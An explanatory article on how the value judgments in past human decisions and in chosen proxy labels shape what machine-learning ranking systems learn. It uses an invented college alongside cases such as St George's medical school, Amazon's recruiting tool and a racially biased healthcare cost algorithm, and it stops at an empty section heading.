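# How the values in past decisions enter the success criteria that AI systems learn

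## How a past decision becomes a training target

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank many kinds of people and options, such as job applicants, patients for a treatment programme and alternative answers to a question. Many learn to do this from records of past human decisions. A bank's system learns from its old loans, and developers train chatbots partly on people's verdicts about earlier answers. The decision-makers' views about what matters, and how much, shaped those records. A system that learns from them learns a success criterion, which is a standard for ranking some people, options or answers above others. That standard can preserve the old views even if nobody who builds or uses the system holds them.

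Most of these systems rest on supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each with features and a label. The features are the recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. The label is the recorded answer, such as whether the applicant repaid. A learning program then adjusts the numbers in a model, a formula that turns features into a score, until the scores are close to the labels. A loss function measures how far apart they are. With squared error, a common choice, a score r for a case with label y adds a penalty of (r − y)², and training makes the sum of the penalties as small as it can. Suppose a case is labeled 0 by mistake and should be labeled 1. A model that scores it 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81, while a model that scores it 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.01. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so matching a wrong label reduces it as much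 as matching a correct one.

### A college and its records

Take an invented college that has kept its files on 1,000 past applicants. It admitted 400 of them, all 400 came, and 300 eventually graduated. The college now wants a model that will rank next year's applicants by merit. Four of the thousand rows look like this:

| Applicant | School marks | Admitted | First-year average | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
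| Adams | 91 | yes | 72 | yes |
| Baker | 84 | yes | 58 | no |
| Cole | 84 | no | – | – |
| Dunn | 62 | no | – | – |

A tutor has also reread some of the files in pairs and noted which applicant in each pair she thought was stronger. She ranked Cole above Baker.

Merit is a construct, the thing people actually care about, and like most constructs it isn't recorded directly. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives a patient's "healthcare need" and the "authenticity" of a student's writing as other examples. The college has to choose something it did record as the target variable, which is the quantity that the labels record and the model learns to predict. A recorded quantity that stands in for a construct is called a proxy. For example, the cost of a patient's care might be a proxy for the patient's need.

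The college has four possible training targets. The most convenient is the admission decision itself, because all 1,000 files have one. A model that learns from it predicts what the past admissions tutors would have done with a new applicant, so "merit" comes to mean what those tutors took it to mean.

Graduation looks more objective because it is a later outcome, but only 400 files have it. The cell for Cole is empty because the college turned Cole away, so more careful record-keeping cannot fill it. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make the general point that when people choose among several actions, the data contain the outcome only for the action they chose. Labels with such gaps are called selective labels.

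First-year grades are a finer-grained proxy for merit than graduation because they distinguish strong students from those who barely passed. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan discuss a very similar case in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They point out that a model that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour those who go on to take easy classes. It would also leave out most of what admissions officers look for, such as leadership, unusual experience, financial need and what a student might add to campus life. Officers who read a whole file can weigh these factors informally, but a college that trains a model has to combine them into one target variable or leave them out.

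The tutor's comparison of Cole with Baker is a preference label. It records which of two cases a person judged better, without giving either a mark. Developers use collections of such comparisons, known as preference data, to train chatbots on people's verdicts.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish systems that replicate human judgments from systems that predict an outcome, and they add that many supposed examples of the second kind actually belong to the first. First-year grades, for example, can look like an outcome because they are recorded as numbers, but each grade depends on a lecturer's decision about what a good essay looks like.

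Baker and Cole have identical school marks, but the admission label ranks Baker higher and the tutor's comparison ranks Cole higher. Graduation and college grades can't be used to compare them, because nobody knows how Cole would have done at the college. If the college wants a ranking, it must first decide which of these records to use as its measure of success.

An early account of what that choice involves is *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay on American employment law that Barocas and Andrew Selbst posted in 2014 and published in 2016. It explains how an employer could discriminate through data without meaning to. A program can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers through the examples it learns from, but discrimination can also enter before any learning, when the target variable is defined. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen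 Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, lists this step first among the routes to discrimination that Barocas and Selbst identified. It gives the example of an employer who wants a system to find "good" employees, which could mean those who sell the most or those who are never late. If immigrants in the city tend to be poorer and live further from work, the second definition counts against them, however well they sell.

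In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that data mining does not objectively assess what is "good"; it estimates what somebody has subjectively defined as good, and "reasonable people will disagree" about the definition. Their argument is conceptual and relies on hypothetical cases, so it shows that a judgment can enter at this step but not how often such a judgment does harm. Some target variables have definitions that few people dispute. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, for example, that people broadly agree on which emails are spam.

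Where people do disagree, the choice of target can change who gets what. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes research on American tax audits in which analysts switched from predicting whether a person had misreported income to predicting how much. The switch spread audits far more equitably, with no fairness rule added. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that choosing the target is often a policy decision, and that developers should not carry sole responsibility for it.

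Developers often choose a target variable for mundane reasons. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose theirs. The interviewees mostly worked with whatever data they had. They considered whether a target captured the concept it was meant to measure, but also its simplicity, its cost, whether it would carry over to other settings, and whether a model could predict it at all. When a target failed on one of these, they sometimes replaced it with another. A college that chose its target this way could end up defining merit as grades because grades were predictable, without anyone having argued that merit consists in grades.

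### Belief, value and noise in a single decision

Choosing the target is one point of entry for values. If the target is a human decision, there is another inside every label.

Suppose the admissions tutors agree that success means graduating. For each applicant they form a belief, p, about the probability of success. Admitting someone who succeeds brings a gain of B. Admitting someone who fails brings a loss of C. Turning an applicant away brings neither, so count it as zero. The expected result of admitting is then

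pB − (1 − p)C,

which is above zero exactly when

p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of a good outcome above which the decision maker says yes. The threshold is 0.5 if B = 1 and C = 1, and 0.75 if B = 1 and C = 3. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so doubling both does not change the threshold.

The formula is standard. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any table of costs and observed that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. This is equivalent because the cost of wrongly rejecting a good applicant is the forgone gain B. A well-known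 German loan dataset comes with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. Elkan objected that these figures measure gains and losses from different starting points, but the threshold is 5/6 either way, so a bank with these costs lends only to people it thinks are at least 83% likely to repay.

Suppose two colleges, East and West, receive the same five applicants and agree on their chances of graduating: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. East regards admitting a student who fails as just as bad as rejecting one who would have graduated, so C = 1 and it admits four. West regards admitting a student who fails as three times as bad, perhaps because of the debt and discouragement the student is left with, so C = 3 and it admits two. The applicants at 0.7 and 0.6 are therefore labeled 1 in East's files and 0 in West's. This difference comes from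 a value judgment, a view about what matters and how much, and not from a mistake about any applicant, but it appears in the data as if it were a fact about the applicants.

Real decisions contain noise as well. A tutor may read the fortieth file of the day less generously than the fourth, or an application may go to a stricter colleague. Some apparent noise is really information missing from the file, such as what a tutor learned about the applicant at an interview. *Classification*, another chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the score with the lowest expected squared error is the average label among cases with the same features. If the tutors admitted 70 of every 100 applicants with a certain profile, the ideal score for that profile is 0.7. Errors in both directions largely cancel in this average, but whatever the tutors did consistently remains, including their threshold.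 Where tutors disagreed about values, the average blends their views. If half of them used a threshold of 0.5 and half used 0.75, an applicant whom everyone rated at 0.6 would get in half the time, and the model would give a score of 0.5, which matches no tutor's verdict.

Preference labels also mix beliefs with values. The tutor who put Cole above Baker may have thought Cole was more likely to graduate, or may have thought them equally likely to graduate and cared more about something else in Cole's file. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences. In its human study, prompting raters to think differently about what a system could do changed the preferences they gave. The college's files record only the resulting decisions,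 which do not show how much a rejection was due to a low estimate of the applicant's chances and how much to a high threshold.

### What it means to transmit a value

A model transmits the values of earlier decision makers if its ranking changes when those values change and the facts about the applicants do not. The facts must stay fixed because the ranking should change when they do. For example, if the college opens a mathematics support centre and students with weak mathematics begin to graduate, a model trained on the new records will rank such applicants higher.

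East and West are a weaker example under this definition than they first appear, because the models trained on their decisions differ mainly in where the line between admission and rejection falls. A model that learns from West's admissions gives middling applicants lower scores than one that learns from East's, so a college that admits everyone above a fixed score will admit fewer people if it uses West's model. But each college applies one threshold to all its applicants and prefers a better chance of graduating to a worse one, so neither model should rank a weaker applicant above a stronger one.

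The order itself changes when decision makers weigh errors differently for different people. Suppose the college pays bursaries to poorer students and counts a failed bursary student as a loss of 3, because the money is lost too, and any other failure as a loss of 1. With B = 1, the threshold is 0.75 for applicants who need a bursary and 0.5 for the rest. The college then rejects an applicant who needs a bursary and has a 0.7 chance of graduating, but admits one who doesn't need a bursary and has a 0.6 chance. A model that learns from these decisions, with financial need or anything correlated with it among the features, will rank the second applicant above the first. Had the tutors counted every failure as 1, both would have got in, and the model would have had no basis for that order. The applicants' chances of graduating are the same in both cases, so the order comes from the college's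 concern about its bursary fund, which the model has learned to treat as part of merit.

Elkan recommended learning probabilities from the data as they are, then working out decisions from the probabilities and the costs. This comes close to keeping values out of training altogether and adding them at the end. Gans generalizes the idea by separating prediction, which is a matter of belief, from judgment, which is a matter of preference. He proves that, under stated conditions on how training responds to the loss, a model that learns probabilities without any built-in preference serves every later decision maker at least as well as one with preferences built in. He allows an exception for users who find it too demanding to apply the right threshold themselves.

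This is good advice for a college that trains on graduation. The college can estimate each applicant's chance of graduating and then apply its own C, and next year's admissions committee can apply a different one without retraining the model. The college still has to defend graduation as the meaning of success, and it still doesn't know whether the 600 applicants it rejected would have graduated. If a college trains on admission decisions instead, the advice comes too late, because the labels already reflect the old tutors' threshold. The model estimates the probability that those tutors would have admitted the applicant. A new threshold lets the college choose how high that probability must be, but doesn't change how the tutors weighed B against C.

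## Models trained to copy the decision itself

Psychologists fitted models to experts' decisions decades before companies used such models to screen job applicants. They wanted to know how experts combine evidence, and whether a formula could stand in for an expert when nobody had recorded how past cases turned out.

Their usual method was linear regression. An expert, known in this literature as the judge, scores a set of cases from a few recorded facts. The psychologist then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the facts as close as possible to the judge's scores. Each fact's weight, or coefficient, is how much the predicted score changes when that fact increases by one and the others stay the same. The label is the judge's score, so the fitting doesn't use outcomes.

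### The model and the judge

The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check each psychologist, and a model of each psychologist, against the diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the person they copied. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

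It may seem odd that a copy could beat the original, given that it never saw a single diagnosis. Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Bored, tired or distracted, he will rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and these random errors can only lower his accuracy. The model gives the same profile the same score every time. On the other hand, it loses any real skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. Goldberg wrote the model's advantage over the judge as

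G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the facts can predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how well one can predict the judge's decisions. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the decisions that the weighted sums miss. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss from skill that the model fails to copy. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The gain is then about 0.07 and the loss about 0.045, so the model predicts the outcome slightly better than the psychologist does.

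Goldberg's other results make the model's advantage look even smaller. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and a model of that average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A simple actuarial formula, built from known outcomes, reached 0.44. Goldberg also quoted a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

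Dawes (1971), in *A case study of graduate admissions*, found the same pattern in a university committee. The committee predicted success in graduate school less accurately than a weighted sum of the variables it considered, a model of its own judgments, or either of two conventional variables alone. Its members believed they were also picking up on other important qualities, but Dawes concluded that trying to do so made their judgments worse. His result gives reason to doubt that admissions officers predict success better by weighing a whole file informally.

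Such studies often measure success by somebody else's judgment, such as first-year grades. Goldberg's benchmark was a diagnosis that other clinicians had made. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Dawes gives faculty ratings of new PhDs as an example of what such models predict. A committee that cared about something other than what these judges valued would score badly without having made a mistake.

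### What happens to a penalty

Suppose a panel scores applicants as follows:

score = 2 × grades − 1 if the applicant has a foreign name + noise.

The noise is +1 or −1, as if each reader tossed a coin. Eight applicants, two of each kind, might receive these scores:

| Grades | Foreign name | Panel's two scores | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 7 and 5 | 6 |
| 3 | yes | 6 and 4 | 5 |
| 4 | no | 9 and 7 | 8 |
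| 4 | yes | 8 and 6 | 7 |

The best-fitting weights for these scores are 2 for grades and −1 for a foreign name. The coin tosses cancel out, as the tutors' errors did at the invented college, but the penalty remains in the weights.

Suppose two new applicants have equal grades, but only one has a foreign name. The panel puts the applicant with the foreign name ahead a quarter of the time, when the coin favours that applicant and goes against the other. The model never does, although its average penalty for a foreign name is the same as the panel's.

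The penalty can also reach people who would have escaped it before. Suppose the panel has four members who divide the files at random. Three of them ignore names, and the fourth deducts 4 points for a foreign name. The average penalty is again 1 point, so that is what the model learns. Three-quarters of applicants with foreign names used to face no penalty, and now all of them lose a point.

Deleting the column for names helps only if nothing else in the file gives the same information. If nothing does, the model takes half a point off everybody, and the penalty no longer affects the ranking. But suppose the file records place of birth, half the applicants were born abroad, and 90% of those born abroad have foreign names, compared with 10% of the rest. If grades are unrelated to either name or place of birth, the model will put a weight of −0.8 on being born abroad. Most of the penalty remains,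 and it now also falls on people born abroad whose names the panel would not have noticed.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

A London medical school used a penalty of this kind. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and one of its admissions assessors, studied how he and his colleagues sifted written applications and wrote a program to mimic them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently than people did. The sift mattered a great deal because assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

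Franglen had the same target, but he worked by hand instead of using regression. He adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, "A blot on the profession", *British Medical Journal*). By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

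In 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission's report, *Medical school admissions* (1988), found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost 3 points on average. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. According to a minister's answer in Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted the allegations as proven.

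In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking an administrator who was processing an application to enter the applicant first as a white man, then as a non-white woman. With nothing else in the file changed, the score rose from 19 to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference matches the penalties the commission reported, 15 points for race and 3 for sex.

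Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and "merely" reflected what was already in the system. For St George's, they rejected the innocent explanation that assessors used foreign names as a rough sign of poor English, because everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of the language.

Copying past decisions closely helped protect the program. When staff reviewed it and noticed that it weighed names and places of birth, Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. His argument was about accuracy, so it was a poor answer to the question of whether the school should weigh these things at all.

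The makeup of the school's student body was also misleading, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains how clearing, the system that fills leftover places after exam results come out, could produce this higher share. Some 37% of non-Caucasian entrants had come through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many applicants whom the school might have rejected in the first round had got the grades and entered this way. This is also evidence that the penalty did not track academic ability.

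The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected. The commission recommended that everyone who takes part in selection with a computer program find out what the program contains. Assessors at other medical schools may have had similar habits, but the habits at St George's were easier to examine because they were written into the program as numbers, and an outsider could test them by changing two entries on a screen.

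### Amazon's recruiting tool

Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that gave job applicants between one and five stars. A team had started work on it in 2014, using résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

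The tool is a real case of the −0.8 in the example above. A model doesn't need a column for sex if the rest of the résumé reveals it. The tool is weaker evidence than St George's that models copy decisions, because Reuters described the résumés but not the exact label that the models learned to predict. A model could learn the same pattern from past hiring decisions or from a record of who worked at the company and did well there.

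### A biased record and a better choice

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a model trained on biased decisions was less biased than the people who made them, contrary to what these cases suggest. A large company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications for software engineering jobs. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, and applicants the company never interviewed counted as failures. The label therefore mixed the screeners' decisions about whom to interview with the interviewers' verdicts on the people they met. The designers did not try to separate the two or to correct for bias.

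The model scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged roughly 800 as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while human screeners reviewed the other half as usual. The company hid the experiment from interviewers and candidates, so nobody could go easier on the model's choices.

On their own, the screeners interviewed about half of the flagged applicants. The automatic interviews added another 30% of the group, whom the screeners would have rejected, and 37% of these passed. They were 14% more likely to receive an offer than the candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The model also favoured people whom screeners tended to pass over, including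 women, racial minorities, graduates of less elite colleges and applicants without a referral.

Cowgill attributes this to noise in the screener's decisions. In his theoretical model, a screener repeatedly chooses between a familiar and an unfamiliar type of candidate. He is biased towards the familiar type, but moods and distractions lead him to pick the unfamiliar candidate in some share of cases, q. If 60% of unfamiliar candidates would pass the interview but only 20% of familiar ones would, the training data contain an offer for the unfamiliar candidate in 0.6q of cases and for the familiar one in 0.2(1 − q). A model trained on these data always picks the type with the higher figure.

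If q is 0.3, the figures are 0.18 and 0.14. The model picks the unfamiliar candidate every time, although the screener did so less than a third of the time. If q is 0.2, the figures are 0.12 and 0.16, and the model always picks the familiar candidate. This is worse than leaving the screener in charge, because the unfamiliar candidate has lost even the one chance in five that his inconsistency provided. With pass rates of p₁ for the better type and p₀ for the other, the tipping point is

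q = p₀/(p₀ + p₁),

or 0.25 in this case. If only 30% of unfamiliar candidates would pass, it rises to 0.4. Cowgill draws the general lesson that a little noise is enough to correct a bias that hides a large difference in quality, while a bias that hides a small difference needs a lot.

This depends on the label. Had the company trained its model only on the screener's choices, the model would have compared 0.3 with 0.7 and picked the familiar candidate. No amount of noise would have helped while the screener still chose that type more often, because the data would not have shown how the exceptions turned out. Noise helps Cowgill's model because it creates accidental experiments whose results were recorded. Goldberg's models had no results to learn from, and they gained only by leaving the noise out.

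The conditions can be set out as follows:

| What the label records | What the past decisions were like | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | Noisy, with no shared bias | Improves on the judges by being consistent |
| The decision alone | Biased | Keeps the bias and applies it every time |
| The decision and its outcome | Biased, with noise below the tipping point | Fixes the bias in place and removes the exceptions |
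| The decision and its outcome | Biased, with noise above the tipping point | Reduces the bias |
| The decision and an outcome that is itself heavily biased | Biased, with any amount of noise | Keeps the bias |

The last row comes from an extension in which interviewers also undervalue one type of candidate. Suppose the interviewers in the example above recorded the successes of unfamiliar candidates at less than a third of their true value. The unfamiliar type would then look worse than the familiar one even if screeners had picked between them at random.

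Cowgill states most of the other limits of his argument himself. The noise must be unrelated to how good the candidates are. If screeners made exceptions only for people who had impressed them at a careers fair, those people would be unusually strong, and a model would learn little from them about the rest of their type. Noise also reduces a bias more easily than it removes one. With q at 0.3, the offers in the data the model learns from have a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, while the true ratio of pass rates is 3 to 1. The two ratios would match only if the screener had chosen at random. Cowgill suggests that people may be inconsistent enough about grades or college subjects for a model to learn better, but that biases about race or gender may be too consistent.

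A model is usually checked by how closely it fits past decisions. But decisions with little noise are easy to predict, so a model fits best where it has the least chance of correcting a bias. St George's took a 90–95% correlation with its panel as proof that the program was ready to use. On Cowgill's account, the correlation should have been a warning that the panel's habits were too regular for the program to do anything except repeat them. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) also worries that experts may be poor people to learn from if they are too consistent, even when they make better decisions than novices.

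The evidence for the experiment's result is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Cowgill writes in his introduction that the strongest gains came from candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts, but in the March 2020 draft the section on the role of noise has a heading and no text. The experiment also covered only one job at one site of one company. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied recruitment for professional services at a Fortune 500 firm and found that conventional models trained on its records improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. They also studied a model that gave extra credit to candidates about whom the firm knew little, deliberately introducing the kind of variation that Cowgill's screeners had introduced by accident. This model improved both quality and diversity.

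A company that lets a consistent model make its decisions also stops producing those accidents, so the next model will learn from records in which the unfamiliar candidates either always got an interview or never did.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly compare AI tools with recruiters, and few compare a model with the people whose decisions it learned from. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a 2026 field experiment, followed applicants into the labour market and found that an AI assessment tool predicted their later employment substantially better than recruiters did. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases that the tool's did not. This makes Cowgill's result seem less likely to be due to chance, but it is evidence about models that copy decisions only to the extent that the tool learned from recruiters' decisions.

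Many employers now use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text rather than one firm's files. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a randomized experiment in which leading models favoured female candidates and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. This pattern differs from Amazon's, and nobody can trace it to a particular panel as the commission could at St George's. Applicants are challenging automated screening in court, notably in a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

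Employers often answer such concerns by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With an AI that favoured one race, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Cowgill saw similar deference among professional screeners, who agreed with 60% of the model's choices when they judged the applications independently and with 85% when they knew what the model had chosen. In his experiment that deference favoured the better candidates, but screeners who defer this readily would also have accepted most of the decisions made by the program at St George's.

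## Success measured by a proxy

A developer who does not want a model to copy past decisions can train it on what happened afterwards, but usually has to choose a proxy for those outcomes. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure how good an employee is. The employer decides that salary is close enough to quality, but salary also reflects what earlier employers thought each person's work was worth.

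### From a business goal to a target variable

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company chose a proxy. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads.

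Some staff thought a lead's quality depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone to whom the dealer would lend. Dealers have different lending rules, so the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people fell in ranges that included scores on both sides of 500, such as 476–525, and the model could sort them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project about two months later.

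Each step was reasonable, and the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of any of them. Yet the two versions of the problem treat people differently. Matching gives almost everyone a chance with some dealer, but it repeats the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 rule excludes everyone below 500, even people a dealer would have lent to, but it might send dealers applicants they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer.

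This was one project at one firm, but the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed worked similarly. They were more willing to compromise on whether a target measured the right thing than on whether a model could predict it. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. A third, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that target.

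### Construct validity

Social scientists have a well-developed way of judging such choices. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it into the study of AI. A measure has construct validity to the extent that people can show, in several different ways, that its results are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. They distinguish seven aspects, which the invented college could apply to first-year grades as a measure of merit:

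| Aspect | What it concerns | At the college |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Students who impress their lecturers should mostly have good grades |
| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Grades leave out leadership and partly reflect the choice of courses |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other measures already known to be sound | Grades should broadly agree with a careful independent assessment |
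| Discriminant validity | Whether it also picks up other constructs | Grades should not follow parents' income more closely than merit does |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that did not go into it | Students with better grades should graduate more often |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded beliefs about the construct | If effort is part of merit, students who work harder should get better grades |
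| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it | Students may start to avoid difficult courses |

Validity is a matter of degree, and people have to argue for it, so no single test can settle it. Developers usually test a model's accuracy on cases they held back from training. The table leaves out that test because it only compares the model's predictions with more of the same proxy. A perfect result would show only that the college's model can predict grades.

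Jacobs and Wallach also point out that people who argue about a measure may be arguing about the construct. Two tutors who agree on what merit is can use evidence to settle whether grades measure it. If one thinks merit is talent and the other thinks it is how much a student has improved, they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements discussed openly, with the people affected taking part, rather than hidden in a formula. Researchers now apply the same framework to newer systems, such as language models that act as judges (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

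### Equal need, unequal spending

Suppose ten patients live near a hospital and ten live far away. In each group, the patients' needs range from 1 to 10 units. The health system spends 100 per unit of need on the nearby patients and 70 on the distant ones, who cannot come in as often.

A model that predicts spending perfectly gives a nearby patient a score of 100 times their need and a distant patient a score of 70 times theirs. A distant patient must therefore have about 1.43 times the need of a nearby patient to get the same score. If a care programme takes everyone with a score of at least 700, nearby patients get in with a need of 7 and distant patients with a need of 10. Of the five patients who get in, four live near the hospital. If the programme had chosen five patients by need, it would have taken both patients at 10, both at 9 and one of the two at 8, so at least two of them would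 have lived far away.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. A model is well calibrated if, among people with the same score, the average recorded outcome matches that score. This model is perfectly calibrated for spending, because everyone with a score of 700 costs 700, wherever they live. It is wrong about need, because one of the two patients with that score has a need of 7 and the other 10. Spending also looks like a good proxy, since its correlation with need across all 20 patients is 0.93.

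Autor (2025) also points out, in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, that a label can be right on average while being too low for one group and too high for another. In the example, average spending is 85 per unit of need. Dividing each patient's spending by 85 therefore gives an estimate of need that is correct on average, but about 18% too high for nearby patients and 18% too low for distant ones.

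Deleting addresses from the data may not help, just as deleting applicants' names may not. If the data still includes past bills, the model can learn that some patients cost less than their illnesses suggest, and it will predict that they will continue to.

### The care-management algorithm

This happened on a large scale in American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. The tool's features came from a patient's insurance claims over the previous year and excluded race. Its label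 was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients with scores above the 97th percentile forward for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

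The software was nevertheless good at predicting costs, the task its developers had given it. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The gap in illness arose because hospitals and doctors spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses.

To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. So they also tried something a developer could do, and trained three new models on the same features with three different labels. The results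 for the top 3% of scores were:

| Label | Share of all spending in this group | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the model found somewhat fewer of the expensive patients. Each of the three models predicted the other two models' labels reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate.

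Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same features and training method. This is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the gap. The manufacturer had not yet put the new label into use, so the result does not show how it would affect who received care.

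Later authors have treated the case as an example of a more general fault. Jacobs and Wallach describe it as a failure of discriminant and predictive validity, because the scores differed by race in ways that health needs did not, and they did not predict health equally well for both groups. Autor compares it with judging schools by exam results and college admissions, which mostly reflect the wealth of pupils' families.

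### Whose decisions the cost label records

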